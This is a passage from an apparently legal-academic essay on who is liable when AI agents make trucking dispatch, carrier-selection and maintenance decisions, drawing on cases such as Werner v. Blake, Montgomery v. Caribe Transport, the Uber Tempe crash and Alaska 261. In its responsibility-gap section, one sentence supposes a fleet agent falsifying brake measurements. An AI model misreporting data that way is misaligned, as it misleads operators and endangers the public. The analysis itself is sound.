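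In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of disparate impact proceed, which allege that the software disadvantaged protected groups whether or not anyone meant it to. Lin reasoned that, if the allegations were true, Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". A company that only sold a spreadsheet program would not be an agent, even if an employer used the program to sort applicants by age. In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the plaintiff has to clear only a "low bar" at that stage.

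The case is still far from a verdict, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone or that Workday was in fact an agent. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for much larger classes and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

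The agent in *Mobley* is a company rather than software. The theory extends liability from the business that uses the software to the business that supplies it, whereas *respondeat superior* would make the user liable for the agent's act. This gives the motorist a reason to consider the integrator's liability as well as the carrier's. But Mobley's claim relies on the words "any agent" in a statute, and the motorist's negligence claim has no such wording to rely on.

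The carrier could defend itself as Workday does. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only job by job. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and lack of replies from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The carrier could ask the court to examine each deferral separately, and point out that trucks inspected on schedule also crash.

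Chang answers the first of these arguments. If recruiters can reject a recommendation but almost never do, the recommendation carries as much weight as an automatic rejection, and the company that supplies it is an agent. By the same reasoning, the fleet agent, not the manager who approves its deferrals in bulk, decides when to inspect the brakes.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how responsibility gets lost when many people build and run a computer system, the "many hands" problem that Interface raises about AI agents. She observed that the people closest to an accident often did not make the decisions behind it. In the brake example, the driver and the maintenance manager are close to the crash, while the people who chose the agent's objective may have left the company years earlier.

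When many people contribute to a harm, the responsible people exist but are hard to identify. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with learning machines, nobody may be responsible. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, so its maker or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang). Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

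Daniel Tigard denies that there is any such gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people have always adapted to new kinds of participant and can adapt to new technology. Glavaničová and Pascucci (2022), in *Vicarious liability*, accept that there may be nobody suitable to hold responsible when an AI system with a design defect causes harm. They propose vicarious liability as the remedy, because it lets the law require payment from someone who was not at fault.

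The carrier is responsible in the brake example even without Tigard's broader claim. Matthias's argument depends on people being unable to predict what a machine will do, but the carrier could foresee the danger of late inspections without knowing which truck would crash. Predicting the kind of harm and roughly how often it will occur is enough to make someone responsible for accepting the risk. The argument for a responsibility gap would be stronger if the agent had started doing something nobody had reason to expect, such as falsifying brake measurements.

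### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, so the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

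Vasquez had been looking at a phone for about a third of the trip. The board named this distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings of what operators were doing.

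Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death. In 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, the operator, was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that is built to crumple in a collision to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human, its operator, takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice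 with because of automation.

Tempe fits the idea only partly. Vasquez was inattentive, and could probably have prevented the death or the worst of the impact. But Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself and gave hardly any warning when it failed. Uber could have foreseen that operators' attention would lapse, and prosecuting the operator did nothing to correct that problem. The crash is weak evidence for a responsibility gap, because investigators traced nearly every technical failure to a choice that someone at Uber had made. It is better evidence for the problem of many hands, because different people made those choices at different times, while Vasquez's lapse was on video.

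### Whether the manager could have caught the errors

The maintenance manager has even less control than Vasquez had. Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking up. The manager receives about 800 deferrals each working day, and reading them more carefully would not help because no log entry shows the added risk.

People do poorly at catching an automated system's mistakes even when the mistakes are visible. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task. Students who monitored the gauges unaided caught 97 percent of the events that mattered. Those who also had a usually reliable automated aid saw the same gauges but caught only 59 percent of the events the aid failed to flag, apparently because they had stopped checking.

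Expertise helps reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80 percent to 20 percent. These radiologists examined each image individually for a disease they had trained to find. A manager approving deferrals in batches would presumably do worse, although nobody seems to have measured that.

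In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, and that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems while shifting responsibility onto the staff who operate them. A carrier that requires a manager to sign every deferral runs the same risk, because the signature does little for safety but makes it easy to blame the manager after a crash.

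The motorist, too, has a reason to use that name. A claim based on the manager's carelessness falls under ordinary *respondeat superior*, so the motorist need not persuade a court to treat a program as an employee. The manager would also be personally liable, though claimants usually collect from the employer, which has the money. The carrier could best reply that no reasonable person could have spotted the danger in 800 entries a day. That might clear the manager, but the carrier would in effect be admitting that its main human check on the agent could not have worked.

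## What have courts decided about truck dispatch, schedules and the choice of carrier?

Courts have hardly begun to hear cases about AI agents that run truck fleets, but for decades they have decided cases about people who do the same work. A motor carrier is a trucking company that hauls goods with its own or leased trucks, and its dispatchers decide which driver takes each load and when it has to arrive. A freight broker runs no trucks itself but chooses which motor carrier will haul a shipper's goods. Dispatchers and brokers make these choices many times a day, usually without anyone checking them. After a crash, the injured person's lawyers may try to trace the crash to one of these choices, as the motorist in the brake example has to do.

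The industry is large enough to keep producing such suits. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), roughly 28,000 brokers arrange transport for about a third of American freight, and more than 780,000 carriers move it. In a separate opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh cited federal figures of about 500,000 reported truck accidents, 5,000 deaths and 114,000 injuries in 2022.

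### Federal rules on schedules and pressure

Federal safety regulations govern some dispatch decisions directly. Section 392.6, in the eCFR's *Title 49*, the government's online edition of its transport regulations, forbids a motor carrier to schedule a run that a truck could finish on time only by breaking the speed limit. The carrier may not permit or require such a run either. J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, gives the distances that make federal officials suspicious when a driver covers them within ten hours:

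| Speed limit | Carrier may have to prove the trip was legal | Officials assume speeding |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mph | 450 to 500 miles | Over 500 miles |
| 65 mph | 550 to 600 miles | 600 miles or more |

An agent could easily check every schedule against these distances before sending it to a driver, so a carrier would have little excuse if its agent sent one that broke the rule.

The rule prohibits only schedules that can't be met without speeding, so it allows a 400-mile run in ten hours even in an ice storm. Section 392.14 requires extreme caution when conditions such as ice, snow, fog or rain affect visibility or traction. Drivers must slow down, and must stop if conditions become dangerous enough. This section is about driving, but section 390.11 requires the carrier to make sure its drivers obey such duties. A dispatch program that penalised a driver for stopping on an icy road would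 work against a rule the carrier must enforce.

Section 390.6 prohibits motor carriers, shippers, receivers and brokers from coercing drivers. Coercion includes threatening to withhold work from drivers to make them break safety rules, and withholding it to punish them for refusing. The driver must have objected and identified, at least in general terms, the rule they would have to break. It is unclear how this would apply to an agent that gave a driver fewer loads after a refusal because its software scored the driver as unreliable. The driver would lose work, but perhaps nobody would have meant to punish them. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions would make coercion easier to prove in such a case.

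Section 392.3 also bars a carrier from requiring or permitting a driver to drive while too ill or tired to do so safely. Section 392.1 requires employees and others who dispatch drivers to be instructed in these rules and to comply with them. Nobody can instruct software in quite that sense, but the prohibition on illegal schedules applies to the motor carrier itself, so the carrier breaks it by scheduling the run, whether a dispatcher or a program worked out the times.

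Many American courts accept the breach of a safety regulation as evidence of negligence in an injury suit, and some treat it as negligence in itself. The injured person must still show that the breach caused the injury. In the best-known recent case about a dispatch decision, the family lost on that point.

### The icy road in *Werner v. Blake*

On 30 December 2014, Trey Salinas was driving a pickup east on Interstate 20 near Odessa, Texas, with Jennifer Blake and her three children as passengers. Freezing rain had left ice on the road. Salinas lost control, crossed a 42-foot-wide grass median and hit an oncoming Werner Enterprises 18-wheeler, all within two or three seconds. The collision killed seven-year-old Zackery Blake and left his twelve-year-old sister Brianna quadriplegic. Jennifer Blake and her other son suffered brain injuries.

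Werner's driver, Shiraz Ali, was a trainee less than a week out of driving school, and his trainer was asleep in the berth behind the seats. Ali was in the correct lane, below the speed limit, and reacted within half a second. But he had been driving at about 50 mph, and the family's trucking expert testified that a careful driver would have slowed to 15 mph or less and left the highway.

The family also blamed the people who had planned the trip. *Werner Enterprises, Inc. and Shiraz A. Ali v. Jennifer Blake* (Hassan, 2023), the opinion of the appeals court that first reviewed the verdict, lists the evidence. Werner had put Ali on a "just-in-time" run, for which it expected every load to arrive on schedule. It could discipline a driver for one late delivery and fire a driver for four. Two weeks before the crash, a supervisor had scored Ali 8 out of 21 in an evaluation. Werner did not tell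 its drivers about the winter storm warning because it considered the storm a local event. Ali's trainer had forbidden him to use the CB radio or the outside temperature gauge, either of which might have warned him of ice.

In 2018 the jury awarded the family almost $90 million. It placed 70 percent of the responsibility on Werner employees other than Ali, 14 percent on Ali and 16 percent on Salinas. The judge had also asked the jurors to divide responsibility in two other ways, leaving out some of the claims against the company.

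| Conduct the jurors considered | Werner, including Ali | Salinas |
|---|---|---|
| The two drivers' negligence | 45% | 55% |
| The drivers' negligence and that of other Werner employees, without the training and supervision claims | 62% | 38% |
| All of this, with the training and supervision claims | 84% | 16% |

The company's share of responsibility for the same crash grew as the jurors considered more of what had happened before it. They evidently had no difficulty seeing office decisions as causes of the collision.

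The appeals court upheld the verdict against Werner in May 2023. According to FreightWaves' *Texas appeals court upholds $100M judgment against Werner*, the court held that trucking companies must not prevent drivers from getting information about dangerous weather as they drive through it, or assign inexperienced or low-scoring drivers to high-pressure deliveries. A programmer could have turned both duties into settings in dispatch software.

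The Texas Supreme Court reversed the judgment on 27 June 2025 and ended the case in Werner's favour. In *Werner Enterprises, Inc. and Shiraz A. Ali v. Jennifer Blake*, Chief Justice Blacklock assumed that Ali had driven negligently and that the family would have escaped harm if he hadn't. But Texas law also requires the negligence to be a "substantial factor" in the injury, meaning a cause that people would ordinarily hold responsible for it. Blacklock reasoned that the pickup's loss of control explained the whole accident, and that the truck's position on the other side of the highway was only a "happenstance of place and time". He observed that the pickup would also have missed Ali if he had been driving at 100 mph.

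The phrase came from *Lear Siegler v. Perez* (1991). A highway worker towing a flashing warning sign stopped on the road, and a driver who had fallen asleep crashed into the sign and killed him. His family sued the sign's manufacturer, arguing that he had stopped only because the sign malfunctioned. They lost because the malfunction explained why the worker was there but not why a car hit him. The same reasoning would protect many routing decisions. An agent's choice of route is a but-for cause of almost every crash on it, since a truck on another road would have met different traffic, but that alone can't make the company liable.

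The claims about dispatch then failed along with the claim against Ali. Blacklock reasoned that an employer's negligent hiring, training or supervision can cause a crash only through the employee's negligent driving, so both kinds of negligence must be proximate causes. The family had argued that Werner's decision to send a trainee into the storm was a separate wrong, but Blacklock disagreed because that decision too had harmed them only through Ali's driving. The court therefore did not rule on whether the dispatch was careless, or whether trucking companies have the two duties that the appeals court described.

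*Werner* makes it harder in Texas to win a claim based on a dispatch decision alone. A reckless schedule matters only if it led to a legal cause of the crash, such as a tired driver running a red light. If the schedule merely put a truck where somebody else lost control, the carrier has a strong defence, however badly it planned the run.

Three of the eight justices who took part in *Werner Enterprises* would have ordered a new trial. Bland argued in a partial dissent that a jury could reasonably find that Ali's speed had made the injuries worse. Werner's own expert had testified that a truck going 15 mph would have stopped before the collision. Earlier that day, another car had slid across the same highway's median and hit an 18-wheeler moving at about 5 mph, and the car's driver was unhurt. Bland's argument about how badly the Blakes were hurt is hard to answer, even if Salinas alone explains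 why there was a collision.

Blacklock also limited the ruling to the driving errors of two motorists and noted that a claim about a defect in a vehicle's design would need further analysis. The court did not overrule *Biggers v. Continental Bus System* (1957), in which it had upheld a verdict against the operator of a speeding bus that hit a car in the bus's lane. The road in that case was narrow and undivided, and the bus driver had at least three and a half seconds to react.

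Texas juries can still find against trucking companies after crashes on ice. In December 2025, a Dallas jury awarded $44.1 million against New Prime over a death in a 133-vehicle pileup in Fort Worth, according to CDLLife's *Trucking company to pay $44.1 million to family of man killed*. The award included $20 million in punitive damages for gross negligence. In a pileup of that size, one driver's loss of control is less likely to be the only cause.

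The motorist in the brake example has a stronger case than the Blakes. The carrier's truck hits the motorist because its brakes fail, so the brake failure explains the collision in the everyday sense that *Werner* requires. *Werner* would help the carrier much more if the motorist had skidded across a median into one of its trucks that happened to be overdue for an inspection.

### Keeping the dispatch office out of the trial

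A carrier may also be able to keep evidence about its dispatching from the jury under the "admission rule", which several lower courts in Texas and courts in some other states apply. Young discussed the rule in a concurring opinion in *Werner Enterprises*. If the employer admits that its driver was at work at the time, and so accepts liability for any negligent driving, the plaintiff cannot also pursue claims about hiring, training or supervision. The argument for the rule is that these claims do not entitle the plaintiff to more compensation, but may make the jury angry enough to award more. Young thought the jump in Werner's share from 45 to 84 percent was a good example of this.

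The Texas Supreme Court has not adopted the rule, but four of the eight justices in *Werner* signed opinions sympathetic to it. A plaintiff might avoid the rule by showing gross negligence, because punitive damages against a company can depend on what its managers did. Young wanted courts to demand real evidence of gross negligence before allowing this.

The rule could matter a good deal where an agent does the dispatching. A carrier could admit responsibility for a tired driver and pay for the injuries, and nobody would examine the program that set the driver's schedule. The injured person would be compensated but get no explanation, and the agent would go on scheduling other drivers in the same way. The rule would help the carrier less in the brake example. The motorist's claim there is about maintenance, and the driver did nothing wrong, so the carrier has no negligent driving to admit.

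### Choosing a carrier with a poor record

In 2017 Shawn Montgomery's tractor-trailer was stopped at the side of a road in Illinois when another truck veered off course and hit it. Montgomery lost a leg. The other driver was hauling plastic pots for a motor carrier called Caribe Transport II, and C.H. Robinson, one of the largest freight brokers in the United States, had arranged the shipment. Montgomery sued the driver and Caribe Transport, and claimed that C.H. Robinson had been negligent in choosing them.

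The usual basis for such a claim is section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under it, anyone who hires a contractor for work that will be physically dangerous if done badly must take reasonable care to choose one who is competent and careful. The hiring company is liable for its own carelessness in choosing, so this is different from vicarious liability. According to the section's official comments, the amount of checking required depends partly on how dangerous the work would be if done badly. Hauling freight on a public highway is presumably among the more dangerous kinds of work.

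The evidence against C.H. Robinson was Caribe Transport's "conditional" safety rating. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration reviews carriers and rates them satisfactory, conditional or unsatisfactory. Montgomery alleged that the agency had found problems with Caribe Transport's driver qualifications, drivers' working hours, vehicle maintenance and crash rate, and that C.H. Robinson therefore knew or should have known that hiring the carrier was likely to lead to crashes.

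For years the outcome of such claims depended on where the plaintiff sued. The Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act, a 1994 federal statute that partly deregulated trucking, preempts, or overrides, state laws related to the prices, routes and services of motor carriers and, since 1995, brokers. The statute makes an exception for states' authority to regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles". The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits held that this exception did not cover claims against brokers, while those for the Sixth and Ninth Circuits held that it did. Montgomery had sued in the Seventh Circuit and lost.

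On 14 May 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Montgomery. Justice Amy Coney Barrett read "with respect to" in its ordinary sense of "concerning". A duty to take care in choosing a carrier concerns the trucks that will haul the goods, so the safety exception covers it. C.H. Robinson objected that this reading would leave nothing for the general rule to cover. Barrett replied that the federal statute would still displace state laws unrelated to safety, which can include laws on how much a carrier may charge.

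A better objection was that another part of the statute displaces state regulation of brokers' services within a single state and has no safety exception. Barrett conceded that the reason for this was not obvious, but preferred "to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute". Kavanaugh noted that everyone in the case agreed the statute still bars claims against brokers over shipments within one state. A broker that used the same AI agent to choose carriers for every load could therefore face a negligence claim over a truck from Dallas to Jackson, but not over one from Dallas to Houston.

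The court ruled only on preemption. It did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been negligent or whether its choice of carrier had caused the crash, and it sent the case back to the lower courts.

Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, thought the case was close. Federal law requires trucking companies, but not brokers, to carry a minimum amount of insurance, which suggests that Congress did not expect people to sue brokers over crashes. But the only federal safety standard for a broker's choice of carrier is that the carrier be registered, so a ruling for C.H. Robinson would have left brokers with no meaningful safety regulation.

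Kavanaugh did not expect brokers to be liable routinely, because a broker that acts reasonably and hires reputable carriers should be able to defend itself, and the requirement of proximate cause should also limit its liability. At the hearing, Montgomery's own lawyer had said that a broker would have no problem if it was "asking the hard questions of the carrier". But Kavanaugh acknowledged that litigation and insurance may be expensive even for brokers that win. The opinion does not specify which questions a broker has to ask or how good the answers have to be.

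### The $604 million verdict against C.H. Robinson

Ten weeks later, on 23 July 2026, a Dallas County jury found C.H. Robinson liable for a crash involving a load it had arranged, along with the truck driver and the carrier, Lupus Superior. The jury awarded $604,025,000, according to Patterson (2026), in *The $604 Million Broker Verdict*. Lupus Superior's truck had run into stopped traffic on Interstate 20 in Mississippi on 25 March 2021 and started a fire involving six vehicles. Jennifer Lipe, Benjamin Brewer and Rhoderick Coleman died in their vehicles. The truck driver also died, and two other people were hurt.

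Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson hammered in $604M watershed broker liability case* describes the two main parts of the plaintiffs' evidence. Federal regulators had flagged Lupus Superior with unsafe-driving alerts for more than a year before the crash. The plaintiffs also said that on the night of the crash, the driver told both Lupus Superior and C.H. Robinson he was too sick to go on, but C.H. Robinson let the delivery proceed instead of rescheduling it.

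C.H. Robinson (2026) disputes much of this. It says that Lupus Superior had completed nearly 270 loads for its customers without an accident, and held a satisfactory rating, the highest available, both when C.H. Robinson chose it and after a federal review of the crash. C.H. Robinson denies that the driver ever contacted it. By its account, Lupus Superior reported that the driver had stopped, C.H. Robinson moved the delivery back four days, and the driver carried on without C.H. Robinson's knowledge.

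The regulator scores carriers in several safety categories to decide which ones to investigate, and the alerts show that Lupus Superior was over the threshold in two categories. But *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* (Lockridge, 2026) quotes a statement by the brokers' trade association, the Transportation Intermediaries Association, that the jury saw safety data that brokers cannot see. If C.H. Robinson did not have the alerts and could not have obtained them, they show that Lupus Superior was dangerous but not that C.H. Robinson was careless. That looks like one of C.H. Robinson's better arguments on appeal.

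Rob Carpenter, a safety consultant whom Lockridge quotes, replies that public records contained enough warnings, including speeding, defective tyres and broken brake lamps. Most of the violations he lists came after the 2021 crash, so a broker couldn't have seen them before it. His stronger evidence is that Lupus Superior had 28 changes to its operating authority in 13 years, mostly because its insurance filings lapsed and were then restored, though some of these changes may also have come after the crash.

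Reports differ on how the jury divided the fault. Lockridge reports that C.H. Robinson received the largest share, while Korczak (2026), in *C.H. Robinson Hit With $604M Verdict After Jury Finds Broker Liability*, puts it at 23 percent, which cannot be the largest of three shares. One possible explanation is that the jury also treated the driver as C.H. Robinson's employee. The company would then be responsible for the driver's share as well as its own, much as Werner was responsible for Ali's 14 percent on top of its own 70 percent.

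That finding also makes the verdict a poor test of how much vetting a broker must do. The jury held C.H. Robinson liable both for its own negligence and as the driver's employer, and an appeals court could accept one ground and reject the other. C.H. Robinson says it did not choose, contact or supervise the driver. By 16 October 2026 the trial judge had affirmed the verdict and the company was appealing. It noted that appeals courts sometimes overturn or reduce such awards.

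### How far software made the choice

Neither C.H. Robinson nor the trade journalists who covered the trial have said whether a person or a program matched Lupus Superior with the load. The company describes its vetting only as a mix of "people, processes, and technology". The crash happened in March 2021, before businesses began using agents built on large language models, so any program involved would have been an older type of software.

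The only specific clue comes from Carpenter, who says C.H. Robinson vets carriers through a service called Highway. He was describing its practice in 2026, which may have been different in 2021. He considers Highway useful for confirming a carrier's identity, which helps prevent frauds such as secretly passing a load on to another company. But he says it wasn't built to judge safety, and a carrier could pass every identity check and still have several deaths in its crash record.

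Something similar could easily happen with an agent. A broker might tell it to use only approved carriers, without noticing that "approved" meant only that a carrier's identity had been verified. The agent would then assign thousands of loads, checking each time that the carrier was approved but never whether it was safe.

### Leaving dispatch and selection to an agent

Nothing in section 411 or the Supreme Court's opinion depends on a human choosing the carrier. A broker that lets an agent choose carriers still has to take reasonable care in choosing them, and a court could examine the rules and data it gave the agent. Those rules are hard to write because more than 90 percent of authorised carriers have no federal safety rating, according to the trade association's figure reported in Overdrive. An agent that required a satisfactory rating would reject nearly all carriers, while accepting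 every unrated carrier would mean approving most of the industry without evidence.

Brokers that react to the verdict by excluding any doubtful carrier could cause a different harm by denying work to safe ones. C.H. Robinson cites research suggesting that up to 20 percent of carriers may lose work because of uncertainty about the standard, not because of poor safety records. The company has an interest in that argument, since it wants Congress to set a national standard. But nearly 90 percent of carriers have five trucks or fewer, and a small carrier's safety record may be too short to distinguish a bad company from an unlucky one. A human broker who knew the owner might make an exception, but an agent applying a fixed threshold would not.

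An agent's records may help either side. A broker who glances at a rating and makes a phone call leaves little record, whereas an agent's log can show every carrier it considered, with the price and safety data for each. If the log showed that the agent regularly passed over carriers with poor records and asked the others for explanations, that would be good evidence of reasonable care. If it showed that the agent had received a warning about one carrier and chosen it because it was $60 cheaper, the plaintiff would need little other evidence. Leaving safety data out of the agent's inputs would not protect the broker. The tug company in *The T.J. Hooper* was liable partly because its crews had no working radios to hear the forecast.

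Another difficulty is that agents can receive messages that no employee reads. Suppose a driver tells a carrier's dispatch agent at two in the morning that he is too sick to continue, and the agent moves the delivery time but does not check that the truck has stopped. That would resemble C.H. Robinson's own account of what happened in 2021, except that a motor carrier is subject to the federal rule against permitting a sick driver to drive. Even if the carrier argued that none of its staff knew, a court might well treat a message to the agent as a message to the company, because the carrier had put the agent there to receive drivers' messages.

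How much a company controls may matter more than whether it uses software. Texas courts have recently refused to hold shippers liable for crashes involving their freight. In one case, from July 2026, two men had died in a collision with a truck hauling goods for Atlas Aerospace, a manufacturer that had left the arrangements to a broker. FreightWaves' *Shipper liability takes another Texas setback; CHRW plays offense* reports that the court found no real evidence that Atlas had controlled the choice of trucking company, tractor or driver, and that recommending routes was not enough to make it liable. A shipper that replaced its broker with its own AI agent would be choosing the trucking company itself, and would lose much of this protection.

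Remoteness is still likely to be the best defence for a company that uses an agent in this way. *Werner* protects a carrier whose dispatching only placed a truck where someone else's mistake led to a crash. The comments to section 411 similarly limit liability for choosing a contractor to harm that results from the quality that made the choice careless. If an agent ignored a carrier's history of bad brakes and the carrier's driver then fell asleep at the wheel, the broker would have a good argument that its mistake had nothing to do with the crash. Caribe Transport's conditional rating covered so many alleged problems that Montgomery may more easily link one of them to the crash. In the example of the agent that postponed a brake inspection, the link is very close because the brakes failed.

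## How can a crash be traced to a deferred repair?

The brake failure explains the collision, as *Werner v. Blake* requires, but the motorist must also show that the postponed inspection explains the brake failure. The carrier will argue that this crash was one of the four that would have happened even without the postponement.

### Why all six victims can lose

Epidemiologists and lawyers have a short formula for such disputes. If R₀ is the risk without the careless conduct and R₁ is the risk with it, the probability that the conduct caused a particular injury is

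(R₁ − R₀) / R₁

The carrier's trucks have a crash risk of 2 in 100,000 without a deferred repair and 3 in 100,000 with one, so the probability that the deferral caused a given crash is (3 − 2) / 3, or one third. The yearly totals don't show which two of the six crashes the deferrals caused.

American civil courts require proof that a fact is more likely true than not. A one-third chance is too low, so a motorist with only the statistics would lose, as would the victims of the other five crashes. Suing together wouldn't help, because even if they proved beyond doubt that the policy had caused two of the six crashes, each would still have to show that theirs was one of the two. The carrier would keep its $8 million and pay nothing for the $10 million of harm.

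The formula gives more than one half only if the conduct more than doubles the risk, and some courts use doubling as a threshold. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected claims that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because none of the plaintiffs' experts would say that it had doubled the risk. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), and added that claimants must resemble the people in the studies they rely on. Under the doubling threshold, deferrals would have to raise the risk above 4 in 100,000.

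The carrier's figures are averages, so some victims could benefit from a comparison limited to trucks and conditions like those in their crash. If a deferral tripled the risk for heavily loaded trucks in the mountains, the formula would give two thirds for a crash involving one of them. The carrier's brake measurements would be the obvious place to look for evidence of such differences.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland went further in a 1999 article, *Relation of Probability of Causation to Relative Risk and Doubling Dose*, and called the doubling rule a methodological error. The formula counts only extra injuries, but careless conduct can also make an injury happen sooner. Suppose a punctual inspection would only have delayed a brake failure from Tuesday to Thursday. The yearly total would be the same, but a different person would have been in front of the truck, so the deferral is a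 but-for cause of the injury to the person hit on Tuesday. One third is therefore closer to a minimum than to an exact answer, but to prove a higher figure the motorist needs evidence about how these brakes failed.

### Which statistics courts accept

Even a favourable statistic may not be enough to prove a claim. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus in Massachusetts forced Betty Smith's car off its course, and she hit a parked car. She could not identify the bus, but only Rapid Transit was licensed to run a bus line on that street. The state's highest court held that the odds perhaps favoured her, but that this was not enough. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1979), ice fell from a yellow truck with a Hertz logo. Hertz owned about 90 percent of such trucks, but here a Michigan appeals court let the claim proceed.

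The common objection that statistical evidence does not depend on the defendant's conduct seems weaker in the brake example. Rapid Transit's share of the buses in Winthrop would have been the same however carefully its drivers drove, whereas the crash rate after deferrals measures the effect of the policy the motorist complains about. A court might reasonably be more willing to consider that rate, but on the average figures, the probability that the deferral caused the crash is still only one third.

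### Evidence from the wreck

The figure of one third is an average over crashes that a deferral almost certainly caused and crashes that it almost certainly did not. The motorist can get stronger evidence by having the truck examined. Brake linings wear down gradually, so an engineer who measures what is left and knows how far the truck has travelled can estimate when they passed the safe limit. If that was before the original inspection date, a competent mechanic would have replaced them and the crash would not have happened. If it was afterwards, a punctual inspection might have found nothing wrong. Evidence that road debris cut a brake hose an hour before the crash would also favour the carrier.

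Courts sometimes help a claimant whose evidence is missing because of the defendant's carelessness. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign California law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its breach had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The motorist could make the same argument, since the missed inspection would have produced a brake measurement.

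In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned similarly. If conduct is careless because it greatly raises the risk of a certain harm, and that harm then follows, a jury may infer that the conduct caused it unless the defendant offers contrary evidence. This reasoning is harder to apply to a deferral that adds one crash to every two that would have happened anyway.

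Good physical evidence would also have to be available very often to change the carrier's behaviour. If only the victims of the two extra crashes could win, they would have to recover in full more than 80 percent of the time for the policy to cost the carrier more than the $8 million it saves. Fires, early settlements and legal costs make that unlikely.

### Alaska Airlines flight 261

Investigators traced the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 to a postponed inspection. The aircraft fell into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A jackscrew, a long threaded bolt that turns inside a nut, moved the horizontal stabiliser, which controls whether the aircraft's nose points up or down. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summary *Anacapa Island, California* (2002), the threads inside the nut had worn away because the airline had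 not lubricated the assembly enough. Contributing factors included longer intervals between lubrications and between inspections, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s approval of those intervals.

According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, Alaska Airlines lubricated the jackscrew every 500 flight hours in 1987 and, after four extensions, about every 2,550 hours in 1996. The interval between wear checks grew from 5,000 hours in 1985 to about 9,550 in 1996. The last extension of the wear-check interval was only from 26 months to 30, but the aircraft were flying more each month, and Alaska was the only American operator of the type with no flight-hour limit on the check. The check was part of a larger maintenance package. Alaska justified postponing the whole package with the histories of five aircraft and did not consider the jackscrew separately.

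Mechanics last checked the wear in September 1997. They recorded measurements of 0.040 inches, the most the manufacturer allowed, and 0.033 inches. The aircraft then flew nearly 9,000 more hours. At the manufacturer's recommended interval, another check would have been due at least 1,800 hours before the crash, and mechanics could have found the damage then. The motorist needs similarly specific evidence. In this case, the wear was gradual, mechanics had measured it, and investigators could estimate when the missing inspection should have taken place.

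The case against the lubrication interval is less direct. The NTSB reasoned that a longer interval raised the risk that one missed or poor lubrication would lead to excessive wear. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that dry residue had plugged the passage that carried grease to the threads. More frequent lubrication might have helped little if mechanics had kept pumping grease into a blocked passage, but it would also have given them more chances to notice the blockage.

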